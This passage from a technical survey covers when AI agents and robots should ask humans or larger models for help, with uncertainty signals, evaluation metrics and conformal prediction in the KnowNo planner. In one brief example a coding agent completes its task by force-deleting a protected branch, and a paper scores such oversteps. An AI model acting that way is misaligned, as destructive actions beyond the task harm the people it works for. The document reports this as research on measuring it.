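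To choose an uncertainty signal, Piatrashyn and colleagues collected 2,411 steps from 100 ALFWorld runs and had GPT-5.2 label each step as helpful or unhelpful. Scores computed on the chosen action separated the two better than scores computed on the reasoning. Mean token entropy did best, with an AUROC of 0.710, followed by sequence probability at 0.704 and perplexity at 0.684. Methods that sampled repeated answers reached at most 0.671 and required more computation. They did not test stated confidence. They also rejected scoring every available action, as Ren and colleagues' approach requires, because it takes too much computation when there are many.

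They set the threshold so that the small model would have asked for help about five times per run on the 100 calibration runs, then tested the agent on 400 new ones. Perplexity gave the best results in use, although it was the weakest of the three at spotting bad steps. With Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the helper, it produced these results on ALFWorld:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Calls to GPT-5.2 | Total cost |
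|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 68.3% | 0 | $9.22 |
| Deferral at random steps | 77.0% | 1,487 | $14.15 |
| Deferral triggered by perplexity | 80.8% | 1,447 | $16.25 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | 9,898 | $45.21 |

The agent asked for help on about 15% of steps, or 3.6 times per run, and matched GPT-5.2 at about a third of the cost. But deferring at random steps gave about 70% of the improvement. The remaining gap of 3.8 points is not large compared with the random result's standard deviation of 2.6 points. The evidence that a larger model helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that perplexity identifies the right moments to call it.

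On MiniGrid, where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, the small model completed 85.5% of tasks alone, 93.0% with random deferral and 95.0% when perplexity triggered deferral. The perplexity trigger also made fewer calls than random deferral, 697 compared with 892. GPT-5.2 alone completed 99.0% of tasks.

Early errors affected the timing of requests on ALFWorld. Most came late in the runs, and Piatrashyn and colleagues say this is because the small model becomes less certain as it goes further down a bad path. Late requests also use more tokens, since the larger model has to read a longer history.

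### "When to ASK": a language model as the helper

In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) used dropout to decide when an agent trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning) should consult a language model. The agent's task, FrozenLake, was to cross a grid to a goal without falling into holes. It earned 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is the share of runs that succeeded.

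At each step, the system ran the agent's network 100 times with 20% dropout and added the two uncertainty measures. If the total exceeded a tuned threshold, it sent a description of the agent's surroundings and the agent's preferred move to a language model, which chose the move. The language models were Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Dropout was the only signal tested, so the experiment can't show whether another signal would have worked better.

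On new maps of the size used in training, asking for help brought no real gain. The agent scored 0.93 on 6×6 maps and 0.79 on 8×8 maps, both alone and with the 72-billion-parameter helper. The system consulted that helper on 24% of steps on 6×6 maps and 29% on 8×8 maps, but the helper almost never changed the move. A 3-billion-parameter helper changed more moves and lowered the score on 8×8 maps to 0.71.

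The large gains came when an agent trained on 8×8 maps had to cross smaller ones. On 4×4 maps, it scored 0.00 alone and 0.95 with a helper of 32 or 72 billion parameters. On 7×7 maps, it scored 0.58 and 0.68 with those helpers. But the system asked for help on every step. Dropout detected that the maps were unfamiliar, which uncertainty signals often fail to do, but it didn't distinguish between easy and hard steps. Always consulting the language model on a new map size would have done just as well. With helpers of 3 and 7 billion parameters, the agent asked just as often and never reached the goal on 4×4 maps.

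### Which signals predict failure

Stated confidence has been the best measure of uncertainty in long research tasks, but only after the agent has finished. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested five models on three sets of questions, most of which required extensive web searches. Confidence stated at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85 and beat every token-probability score in all 15 combinations of model and question set. Halfway through a run, no signal averaged more than 0.60. A rule that flagged runs with stated confidence below 80% at the halfway point was right about 68% of the runs it flagged, but 62% of all runs failed.

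Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to agents changing direction. In one set, 87% of runs contained at least one abandoned line of search, so early confidence often described an approach the agent later dropped. By contrast, in command-line tasks, where actions alter files and are harder to abandon, halfway AUROCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.78. The best time to ask may also vary. Kaddour and colleagues found that estimates made before a task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews afterwards, though the differences were not always significant.

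In customer service and other tool-use tasks, the results are less consistent. Bouchard and Chauhan compared three approaches across five models and four sets of tasks. The best scores of each type for each model and task set had an average AUROC of 0.63 for token probabilities, 0.69 for the model's assessment of its own transcript, and 0.71 for agreement between the actions in repeated runs. The AUROC for token probabilities also depended heavily on how the system combined them across steps. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, averaging sequence probability over all steps gave 0.73, and using only the first step gave 0.23.

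Stated confidence sometimes did worse than token probabilities. On airline tasks, Qwen3.5-9B's stated confidence scored 0.43 and the sequence probability of its last step scored 0.58, but this is weak evidence because the comparison includes only 13 failures. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, found the reverse order for the larger Qwen3.5-27B on airline tasks, where stated confidence scored 0.49 and sequence probability scored 0.21. Neither would be useful as a trigger. Ma and colleagues' own method, which tracks how uncertainty passes between related steps, averaged 0.66 for this model across three benchmarks, compared with 0.61 for the best existing method they tested.

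An uncertainty signal should at least predict failure better than a step counter, which uses how long the agent has been working. In Lin and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, the counter had an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 0.53 for the model's stated chance of completing the task. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 0.77 and 0.29, so the model tended to be more confident in runs that failed. Failed runs in ALFWorld usually continue until the step limit, which gives the counter an advantage. When Gemini 3.1 Pro answered questions that took about three steps each, the counter did no better than guessing, and the model's stated confidence predicted failure better.

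## Measuring task success against the number of requests

A signal can predict failure well and still trigger requests that aren't worth making. To judge a trigger, a designer needs to know how often tasks succeed and how much help the agent used, because it is easy to improve one by ignoring the other.

The success rate is the number of tasks completed divided by the number attempted. If the helper is always right, a robot that asks at every step scores 100%, even though the helper has made every decision. Lucky guesses also count as full successes. A robot that picks at random between two plastic bowls is right half the time, and its score rises as much as if it had asked. *HIL-BENCH* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) criticizes earlier coding benchmarks on these grounds.

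An agent can also complete a task in a harmful way. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which tests agents on vague instructions for managing software systems, gives the example of an agent that completes its task by force-deleting a protected branch of a code project. The paper therefore also reports an overstep rate, the share of runs in which the agent acted on the wrong object or went beyond what the task needed.

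The help rate is the share of steps or tasks in which the agent asks for help. It has the opposite fault, because a robot that never asks gets a perfect score of zero if lower is better. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) points out that a robot should ask whenever its instructions are ambiguous. If 20 of 100 instructions are ambiguous, the ideal help rate is 20%, and a robot with a rate of 10% must have guessed on at least 10 of the ambiguous ones.

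### Counting requests

The help rate per step is the number of steps with a request divided by all steps. The help rate per task is the number of tasks with at least one request divided by all tasks. If the agent asks with probability h at each of T independent steps, the rate per task is

1 − (1 − h)^T.

If an agent asks for help on half of its steps, and each request is independent of the others, it will ask at least once in 87.5% of three-step tasks. When Ren and colleagues had a robot arm sort three toy food items, it asked on 58% of steps and in 92% of tasks, close to the 93% expected if requests were independent.

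When requests cluster, the help rate per task can't be calculated from the help rate per step alone. Suppose a robot does ten tasks of ten steps each and asks for help ten times. Its help rate per step is 10%, but its help rate per task is 100% if it asks once in every task and 10% if it asks at every step of a single task. The rate per task is the same whether the robot asks one question or ten within a task, and the rate per step falls if an agent makes the same number of requests but divides its work into smaller steps.

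Neither rate shows whether the agent asked at the right times. Liang and colleagues add an over-ask rate, the share of clear instructions on which the robot asks, and an overstep rate, the share of its unaided decisions that are wrong. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* also reports an overstep rate, but divides by all runs. Dividing by unaided decisions can mislead. A robot that acts alone on 2 tasks in 100 and gets 1 wrong has an overstep rate of 50%, while one that acts alone on 80 and gets 8 wrong has a rate of 10%, despite making eight times as many mistakes.

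Some robots build a prediction set of the candidate actions whose scores pass a threshold, and ask for help when the set contains more than one. The average set size measures how much the robot has narrowed down its options, but not how often it asks for help. Over four decisions, sets of 1, 1, 1 and 5 options average 2 and lead to one request, while sets of 2, 2, 2 and 1 average 1.75 and lead to three. When Ren and colleagues switched their kitchen planner to an instruction-tuned version of the same language model, the average set shrank from 2.22 options to 1.86, but the help rate stayed at 67%.

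Set size also doesn't show which options are in the set. Liang and colleagues describe a robot told to bring a soda whose set contains Coke, Sprite and an apple. The robot asks for help, and the usual scoring records a success because the set includes the drink the person wants, but the question is a bad one because it offers an apple. Their exact set rate counts only sets that contain all the valid options and no others.

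### Curves of success and risk

The success-versus-help curve plots the success rate and help rate at each setting of a threshold. Ren and colleagues drew theirs by varying the robot's target error rate from 25% to 1%. A curve can show faults that a single setting would not. One of the methods they compared, which polled the language model 20 times, stopped improving beyond a certain help rate because sometimes none of the 20 answers was right.

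A curve of task success against number of requests should be compared with the curve for asking at random. If a robot completes 60% of single-step tasks alone and its helper is always right, asking on a random 30% of tasks raises its success rate to 72%. If a trigger reaches 75% with the same number of requests, only 3 points of its 15-point gain come from choosing when to ask. The curve alone does not determine how often to ask, and if two curves cross, neither trigger is better at every number of requests.

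Researchers who study systems that can decline to answer use a similar plot, the risk-coverage curve, which shows selective risk against coverage. Coverage is the share of cases that the system handles by itself, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. (In conformal prediction, coverage means the probability that the prediction set contains the correct action.) The errors can have different weights here too, as *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) notes.

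*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the usual way of reducing the curve to one number, the area under it. Rank the N cases from most to least confident, let R(i) be the selective risk on the top i cases, and average:

AURC = (1/N) × [R(1) + R(2) + … + R(N)].

A smaller area under the risk-coverage curve is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* interprets this area as the expected risk when coverage is chosen uniformly at random. The area therefore gives as much weight to an agent that asks about 95% of its cases as to one that asks about 5%, though most owners would prefer one to the other.

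Errors on the most confident cases have the largest effect on the area under the risk-coverage curve because they count at every level of coverage, including levels with very few cases. Suppose two agents each handle ten cases. One makes a single error, on its most confident case, and the other makes two errors, on the cases it ranked fourth and fifth. Their areas are 0.29 and 0.19, so the agent with twice as many errors looks better. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) shows that the area can improve even when accuracy and the ranking of cases both get worse. It proposes dividing the errors by all cases instead of only the ones the system handled. The areas then become 0.10 and 0.13, so the agent with fewer errors scores better.

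Both versions leave out the outcomes of cases the agent hands over, so the curve is the same whether the helper gets all of them right or only half.

### Budgets and prices

A help budget is the maximum number of requests allowed, either per task or on average. Success under a budget of B requests per task is

S(B) = tasks completed with at most B requests ÷ tasks attempted.

Measuring success under a fixed request budget suits a helper whose time is limited, but the result depends on whether the limit applies to each task or to the average across tasks. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks each need two answers and the rest need none. An agent limited to one request per task can complete those 20 only by luck, while an agent limited to an average of 0.4 requests per task can ask all 40 questions. The measure also gives no credit for unused requests, and success at one budget is weak evidence of success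 at another.

The alternative is to put a price on each request. If a success is worth 1 and a request costs c, the net score is

successes − c × requests.

Suppose that over 100 tasks, agent A succeeds on 90 with 60 requests and agent B succeeds on 80 with 20. If the score is the number of successes minus c for each request, A scores 90 − 60c and B scores 80 − 20c. A's ten extra successes take 40 extra requests, so B scores higher once c exceeds 0.25. Agent C, which succeeds on 70 tasks without asking for help, overtakes B once c exceeds 0.5. Dividing successes by requests hides these thresholds, since it gives 1.5 for A, 4 for B and infinity for C whatever the value of c.

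The break-even point, in successes per request, is uncertain. If A and B each attempted a separate random sample of 100 tasks, the 95% interval for the 10-point difference in success rate runs from about 0 to 20 points. Even if the numbers of requests are exact, the break-even point could be anywhere from about zero to half a success per request.

A fixed penalty per request also leaves out burdens that vary. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026), requests queue for an expert, and each one adds a penalty for every round it waits. If the expert has an even chance of finishing one request per round and the penalty is 1 per waiting request per round, clearing a single request adds 2 on average and clearing a queue of four adds 20. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies a small model that can hand a problem to a larger one partway through its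 answer, and its measure includes the computation used at each step before the handover. Two agents with equal success and equal numbers of requests can then score differently because one worked for much longer before asking.

### The YRC-Bench score

The right price is often unknown, so Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, score agents over a range of prices. In their benchmark, YRC-Bench (for "yield and request control"), an agent called the novice decides at every step whether to act or let an expert control its body. The score for a step is the reward from the task, minus a charge if the expert was in control:

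charge = α × (the expert's average total reward ÷ its average number of steps).

The fraction is the expert's average reward per step on the test tasks, and α is a penalty weight between 0 and 1. At α = 1, an agent that always leaves the expert in control scores about zero, because its penalty equals the expert's average reward.

Suppose the expert earns 10 points over 20 steps, so each step of expert control carries a penalty of 0.5α. Constant expert control then scores 10 − 10α. A novice that hands 8 steps to the expert and earns 9 points scores 9 − 4α, and one that works alone and earns 6 points scores 6 at every α. YRC-Bench plots the average score at six values of α, from 1/6 to 1, and takes the area under the curve. The areas are about 5.6 for the novice that hands over 8 steps, 5.0 for the one that works alone and 3.5 for constant expert control.

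The novice that hands over 8 steps does better by area, but the one working alone does better whenever α is above 0.75. For someone who already knows α, the score at that value is therefore more useful than the area. Because the penalty depends on the number of steps under expert control, one eight-step handover is penalised as much as eight one-step handovers, though a human expert would probably find the eight much more disruptive. Danesh and colleagues list the fixed penalty as a limitation.

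### Regret

Regret is the expected cost of the agent's decisions minus the expected cost of the best policy's decisions. Saketos and colleagues prove that, in their setting, regret equals the sum of the extra costs of the agent's wrong decisions, each measured when the agent made it. Acting and asking both have zero regret when their costs are equal.

In the earlier case, an error loses four minutes and a request takes one. An agent that acts with a 30% chance of being right has an expected loss of 2.8 minutes, so its regret is 1.8 minutes. If it acts with a 74% chance, its regret is only 0.04 minutes. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju instead score models by the share of decisions that match the option with the lower expected loss. By that measure, an agent that acts when it should ask in ten of 100 decisions, each with a 74% chance of being right, scores 90%. An agent that does so only once, with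 a 30% chance, scores 99%. But the first agent does better on total regret, with 0.4 minutes against 1.8.

Calculating regret requires knowing the true chances of success, which are usually known only in simulations. Shaikh proves that, for an agent that estimates these chances from labelled past runs, the upper limit on regret shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving the limit takes four times as many runs. Danesh and colleagues approximate the best policy by training a policy with access to the expert and the test tasks, because a person can't easily tell when an AI agent needs help.

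What zero regret means depends on which policy the agent is compared with. Saketos and colleagues compare it with the best policy that sees the same confidence levels, so regret measures only the loss from having to learn what those levels mean. A calibrated agent that gives every task the same confidence can therefore have zero regret, though it can't tell which tasks it should ask about. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) measures regret against a mentor who may not be perfect. It also requires that the agent ask on a shrinking share of steps, approaching zero. Without that condition, an agent could reach zero regret by always asking the mentor and copying the answer.

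### Ask-F1

The measures so far can show that an agent asks too much or too little, but not whether its questions concern the right things. In HiL-Bench, the benchmark by Trinh and colleagues, each task has between three and five known gaps, such as a missing value or two requirements that contradict each other. The agent can ask questions, and a language model playing the human gives an answer only if the question targets one of the gaps. The score, Ask-F1, combines two shares:

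precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions

recall = gaps resolved ÷ all gaps

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent resolves four of them with 50 questions, only four of which are relevant. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 0.128 ÷ 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%. An agent that resolved the same four gaps with five questions would score 80%.

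A higher Ask-F1 does not always mean a better result. An agent must resolve every gap in a HiL-Bench task to pass. If a task has five gaps, an agent that asks ten questions, five of them relevant, and resolves all five gaps scores 67% and can pass. An agent that asks only four questions, all relevant, and leaves the fifth gap open scores 89% and fails. The formula also doesn't penalize repetition, so an agent that rephrases the same relevant question ten times keeps a precision of 100%.

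Ask-F1 doesn't account for timing, so an agent that asks before it starts work gets the same score as one that asks after building the wrong thing. It also doesn't account for whether a question takes a second or an afternoon to answer. Nor does it account for the stakes, so a gap about the wording of a warning message counts as much as one about which database to delete. Computing the score requires a complete list of the gaps, which exists for a benchmark but rarely for ordinary work.

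### Choosing a measure

A buyer choosing between two products should run both on its own tasks and compare their net scores, using its own estimates of how heavily to count a request and each kind of mistake. If the buyer can't settle on a weight for requests, the break-even weight, at which the two net scores are equal, is more useful than an area under a curve. A company choosing between agents A and B needs to know only whether avoiding one request is worth more or less to it than a quarter of a success.

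The success-versus-help curve is the best guide for tuning a threshold because it shows how many more tasks would succeed with a few more requests. Suppose that going from 20 to 30 requests per 100 tasks adds six successes and going from 30 to 40 adds two. Each extra request then adds 0.6 successes on average in the first range and 0.2 in the second, so a designer who requires at least 0.25 extra successes per request should stop at 30. If the helper can answer only a fixed number of requests a day, the designer should instead choose the threshold that uses all of them.

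Records from ordinary use are not enough to draw this curve, because nobody finds out whether an agent that asked for help would have succeeded alone, and often nobody checks the result when it goes ahead without asking. Lin and colleagues recommend switching off the agent's ability to stop or ask during the evaluation, or correcting for its effect on the data. Evaluators can also test pairs of instructions that differ only in whether a detail is missing.

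Trinh and colleagues found Ask-F1 too sparse to train on directly, so they gave the model 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and subtracted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. They added a final reward for the share of gaps it had found. Not counting the final reward, asking a question raises the model's expected reward if the question has more than a 25% chance of targeting a new gap. If the penalty were 0.3, the chance would have to be above 50%.

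## Conformal prediction over a robot's candidate plans

A designer can choose how often the robot must succeed and use that to set a threshold for asking for help, without assigning penalties to errors and requests. KnowNo ("Know When You Don't Know"), the planner that Ren and colleagues built for their kitchen robot, does this with conformal prediction, a general method for turning a model's confidence scores into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The designer picks an error rate, such as 15%, and a calibration set of labelled examples determines how much confidence an action needs to be included in the set of answers.

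### From an instruction to a question

KnowNo gives a language model a description of the scene, the user's instruction and a few examples from other scenes, and the model writes four candidate next steps that differ in meaning. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the list to reduce the effect of any preference the model has for particular letters. It then asks the model which option is correct and reads the probability the model assigns to each letter from A to E.

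The fifth option is correct whenever all four candidates are wrong, so every list contains a correct answer for the model to score.

The options whose probability reaches the threshold form the prediction set. If the set contains one action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose from the set. The program can turn the options into an ordinary question, such as "Do you like peanut butter or not?" when the robot has to decide which of two plates to put the peanut butter on. If the right choice is the unlisted option, the person supplies the missing action. If nothing in the set is right, the person stops the robot.

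### Setting the threshold

To calibrate KnowNo, someone goes through a set of example scenes and marks the correct option in each. Each example then gets a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. A score of 0.05 means that the model put 95% on the right answer, and a score of 0.93 means that it put only 7% there. With N examples and a target error rate of ε, the cut-off is the kth smallest score, where

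k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose there are 19 examples and the target error rate is 15%. Then k is 20 × 0.85, or 17. Suppose also that the 19 scores, from smallest to largest, are

0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.25, 0.30, 0.36, 0.42, 0.50, 0.58, **0.70**, 0.81, 0.93.

The 17th smallest is 0.70, so an option stays in the prediction set if its probability is at least 1 − 0.70, or 0.30. With a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter, the model might give these probabilities for a clear and an ambiguous instruction:

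| Option | "Place the plastic bowl in the microwave" | "Place the bowl in the microwave" |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Put the plastic bowl on the hob | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Put the metal bowl on the hob | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| An option not listed here | 0.03 | 0.04 |

For the clear instruction, only one option reaches the 0.30 threshold, so the robot heats the plastic bowl without asking. For the ambiguous one, the options for both bowls reach it, so the robot asks which to use.

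With a target error rate of 25%, the cut-off would be the 15th smallest score, 0.50, and the robot would heat the plastic bowl after either instruction. With a target of 5%, the cut-off would be 0.93, so any option with a probability of at least 0.07 would stay in the set, and the robot would also offer the hob when it asked about the ambiguous instruction. With a target of 1%, k would be 20, but there are only 19 scores, so every option would stay in the set and the robot would always ask.

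### Why the set contains the correct action

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) proves coverage with a short ranking argument. The new instruction also has a nonconformity score, though the robot can't calculate it without knowing the correct option. The correct option is in the prediction set exactly when this score is no higher than the cut-off.

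If the 19 examples and the new instruction come independently from the same source, they are interchangeable, so the new instruction's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the scores are sorted from smallest to largest. It is below the 17th smallest calibration score if it takes one of the first 17 places, which happens with probability 17/20, or 85%. In general the probability is k/(N + 1), and the rounding in the formula for k keeps this at or above 1 − ε. If no two scores are equal, coverage is also at most 1 − ε + 1/(N + 1), which is 90% with 19 examples. Ties can only raise coverage.

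The argument uses only the order of the scores, so the model's confidence doesn't have to be calibrated, or even sensible. Suppose a model puts 90% on its top option whether it is right or wrong. The calibration examples it gets wrong then have scores of 0.90 or more. If there are enough of them, they raise the cut-off, and more options enter every set. The cost-based rule doesn't correct for overconfidence in this way.

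Bad scores make the robot ask for help more often. If each option's score were a random number unrelated to the option, a large calibration set would still produce prediction sets that contain the correct option about 85% of the time, but they would also contain each wrong option about 85% of the time. The average set would hold about 4.25 of the five options, so the robot would ask almost every time. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the guarantee always holds, but the scores determine whether the sets are useful.

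The proof requires the calibration examples and the new instruction to come from the same source. If the examples don't represent what the robot meets in use, the 85% guarantee no longer holds.

### From an average to a particular robot

The 85% in the proof is a marginal guarantee, meaning that it averages over the random choice of both the calibration examples and the new instruction. It would apply to a designer who collected 19 fresh examples before every instruction, but a real designer calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for months. An unlucky set of examples can make that threshold exclude too many options.

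Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, showed how to calculate this risk exactly. If no two scores are equal, the coverage from a fixed calibration set follows a beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. Its parameters are k and N + 1 − k, where N is the number of calibration examples and the cut-off is the kth score. With 19 examples and a cut-off at the 17th score, about 44% of calibration sets give coverage below 85%, and nearly 5% give coverage below 70%.

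Ren and colleagues use 400 examples and aim for 99% assurance, meaning that 99 out of 100 such sets of examples would give the target coverage. They get this by calibrating to a stricter error rate than the one they want. For 85% coverage, the ordinary formula would put the cut-off at the 341st smallest score. For 99% assurance, it has to be the 357th, which corresponds to an error rate of about 11%. Average coverage rises to 89%, and the robot asks for help somewhat more often. With fewer than 29 examples, no score is high enough to give 99% assurance of 85% coverage, so the robot has to keep every option.

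Even with this stronger guarantee, the 85% is an average over instructions. If 80 of 100 instructions are clear and 20 are ambiguous, covering all the clear ones and only 5 of the ambiguous ones gives 85% overall. The robot would then get the other 15 ambiguous instructions wrong, even though asking matters most when instructions are ambiguous.

No method can fix this completely. Vovk proved that if exact inputs never repeat, a method that guarantees 85% coverage for every input, whatever the source of the data, has to include each option at least 85% of the time. With five options, the sets must then average at least 4.25 options. A designer can instead calibrate separately for each kind of instruction, which gives each kind its own 85% guarantee. But this requires enough examples of every kind and a way to tell the kinds apart, and reliably telling ambiguous instructions from clear ones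 is already most of the robot's problem.

The guarantee is useful when nobody can check individual actions. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) uses KnowNo as its example, since the robot cannot verify which bowl the user means. Conformal prediction limits how often the robot is wrong over many instructions, but it does not identify which actions are wrong.

### Tasks with several steps

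The ranking argument fails if each step of a multi-step task counts as a separate example, because what the robot does at one step affects what it sees at the next. Ren and colleagues treat the whole task as one example and score it by its worst step. If the model gave the three correct actions in a task probabilities of 0.90, 0.40 and 0.75, the task's nonconformity score is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. Calibration then proceeds as before, with one score per task.

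The robot can apply the resulting threshold one step at a time, without knowing what comes later, because the lowest of several probabilities reaches the threshold exactly when all of them do. If the lowest probability given to a correct action during a task reaches the threshold in 85% of tasks, the prediction set contains the correct action at every step in those tasks.

A second difficulty is that the calibration tasks contain only correct actions, so they don't cover the situations a robot gets into after a mistake. The proof works without those situations. As long as every set so far has contained the correct action, the robot has taken that action, either alone or after asking, and is still in a situation like those in the calibration set. It can reach other situations only after a step where the set lacks the correct action, and that task is already counted as a failure in the 15%.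 *CoFineLLM* (2025), a later planner, also scores whole missions by their worst step.

Longer tasks lead to more requests for help. Suppose the correct action's probability falls below 0.30 on 5% of steps, independently. A threshold of 0.30 then excludes the correct action at least once in 14% of three-step tasks, which is within a 15% target, but in 40% of ten-step tasks. The threshold has to fall to meet the target on the longer tasks, and the prediction sets then grow at every step, including the easy ones.

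Sometimes several actions are acceptable, as when the user asks for a soda and either Coke or Sprite will do. Calibration then uses the acceptable option with the highest probability. When the robot asks for help, it lists the options in order of probability, and the proof requires the person to choose the first acceptable one. The robot still asks for help when the set contains both drinks, even though the user would be happy with either.

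### Experiments on simulated and real robots

Ren and colleagues used PaLM 2-L, a Google language model from 2023, in most of their tests. They mainly compared their method with Simple Set, which uses the same letter probabilities but treats them as accurate. It adds options from most to least probable until the total passes the target, for example 85%. Two other methods relied on the prompt alone. One asked the model to list the options that might be correct, and the other asked it to label its chosen action "certain" or "uncertain".

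The first tests took place in a simulator, where a robot arm had to move coloured blocks and bowls on a table. Each instruction was vague about the object ("receptacle" for a bowl), the number ("a few blocks") or the position ("next to the green bowl", when the user had a particular side in mind). With a target success rate of 85% and 200 trials for each method in each setting, KnowNo stayed closest to the target overall. It asked for help on 18% of tasks with vague objects, 79% with vague numbers and 69% with vague positions, so the same success target can require very different amounts of work from the user. Prompting for a list of possible options worked worst, succeeding in 35% of tasks with vague positions.

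The second test used a real arm to sort three toy food items onto two plates, one for food the user liked and one for the rest. The researchers set the user's preferences for all 28 toy items but told the model only 10 of them. The target success rate was 75% for the whole task, and KnowNo and Simple Set were each tested in 50 trials. The third test used a mobile robot in an office kitchen with a counter, drawers, bins and a microwave. Each task had a single planning step, and the target success rate was 85%.

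| Test and method | Correct plans | Tasks completed | Average options in set | Steps with a request | Tasks with a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy food, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% | 92% |
| Toy food, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% | 100% |
| Toy food, never asks | 41% | 38% | – | 0% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% | 81% |
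| Kitchen, never asks | 62% | 51% | – | 0% | 0% |

The comparison favored Simple Set, because the researchers first tuned its target in simulation until it made as many planning errors as KnowNo. Without that tuning, it asked for help on 87% of steps in the toy food task. KnowNo completed 74% of tasks and Simple Set 72%, a difference of one trial in 50. KnowNo's gain was that it asked for help less often, about 87 times against Simple Set's 108 if every toy food trial had three steps.

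KnowNo's questions raised the completion rate on toy food tasks by 36 percentage points compared with never asking, at an average of 1.74 questions per task. By the earlier rule for weighing failures against questions, asking is worthwhile if a failed task is more than about five times as bad as a question. The help rate looks reasonable because the model was given no preference for 18 of the 28 items.

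The kitchen result is harder to defend because KnowNo asked for help on 67% of instructions, when it had reason to ask on at most 43%. The researchers drew the instructions evenly from seven types. Two were unambiguous, such as "Bring me a Coke". In two more, any of several objects would do, as with "Bring me a cola" when there was a Coke and a Pepsi. A robot that recognized these four types would have reason to ask about at most the other three.

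KnowNo could also miss real ambiguity. In one scene with a top drawer and a middle drawer, the user said "Put the soda in the drawer". KnowNo's prediction set contained only the top drawer, so the robot used it. This was the drawer the user meant, but the goal had been chosen at random from the two. Ren and colleagues attribute the narrow set to the model's bias towards top drawers. The same set would lead to an error if the user meant the middle drawer, and the 15% error allowance leaves room for such errors.

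In a smaller test with two robot arms, every instruction was ambiguous, mostly about which arm to use. KnowNo's plans were correct in 84% of cases, against a target of 85%, and it asked for help in 92%. In 10 trials on the real arms, it succeeded 9 times and asked for help 9 times.

### Poorer scores, more questions

Ren and colleagues also ran the kitchen planner with GPT-3.5, without the physical robot. This model favoured the letters D and E over A and B, regardless of the options' content. Its plans were still correct 87% of the time, but the average set grew from 2.22 options to 2.50, and the help rate rose from 67% to 86%. The extra help from the user compensated for the model's worse scores, so the guarantee held, as the proof implies.

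Scoring each plan by the probability of its whole sentence instead of its letter had a similar effect. In the simulated tasks with vague numbers, where the candidate plans varied most in length, the robot asked for help on every task with either sentence score, compared with 79% of tasks with the letters. Correcting the sentence scores for length made no real difference, which suggests that the multiple-choice format helps the model not only by removing the effect of length.

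Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) tested the method independently in *AmbiK*. They first repeated the kitchen experiment on Ren and colleagues' 300 instructions with a newer version of GPT-3.5, and got a success rate of 79% and a help rate of 80%, which they regard as consistent with the original. They count 170 of those instructions as ambiguous, so the robot's 240 requests for help must have included at least 70 of the 130 clear ones.

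They then wrote a harder test of 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions that differ by one detail, such as pouring coffee into "a ceramic mug" or "a mug" when there are several mugs. After calibration on 100 examples, the conformal planners, including KnowNo, usually asked for help on nearly every instruction or nearly none, whether or not the instruction was ambiguous. KnowNo's prediction set was larger for the ambiguous instruction than for the clear one in only 27% of pairs with GPT-3.5 and 16% with GPT-4. In most comparisons, the simpler method of having the model label its own answer "certain" or "uncertain" produced more accurate predictions.

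Ivanova and colleagues think this happens because these models, especially the GPT ones, give their first choice a much higher probability than the rest. Calibration can't correct that. Suppose a model always puts nearly all its probability on one option, and the target error rate is 15%. If that top option is wrong in clearly more than 15% of the calibration examples, the cut-off lands among the very high scores, nearly every option stays in the prediction set, and the robot always asks for help. If the top option is wrong less often, only that option stays in the set, and the robot never asks. KnowNo works well only with a model that spreads its probability when an instruction is ambiguous. The models in this test are now old, but the calibration arithmetic is the same for any model.

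### Small sets and few questions

Ren and colleagues also claim that KnowNo keeps human help to a minimum, based on a theorem by Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016). If the scores are the true probabilities of each option, keeping every option above a single threshold gives the smallest average set of any method with the same coverage. Ren and colleagues suggest that large language models' scores may come close to the true probabilities, but the letter bias in GPT-3.5 shows that they don't always.

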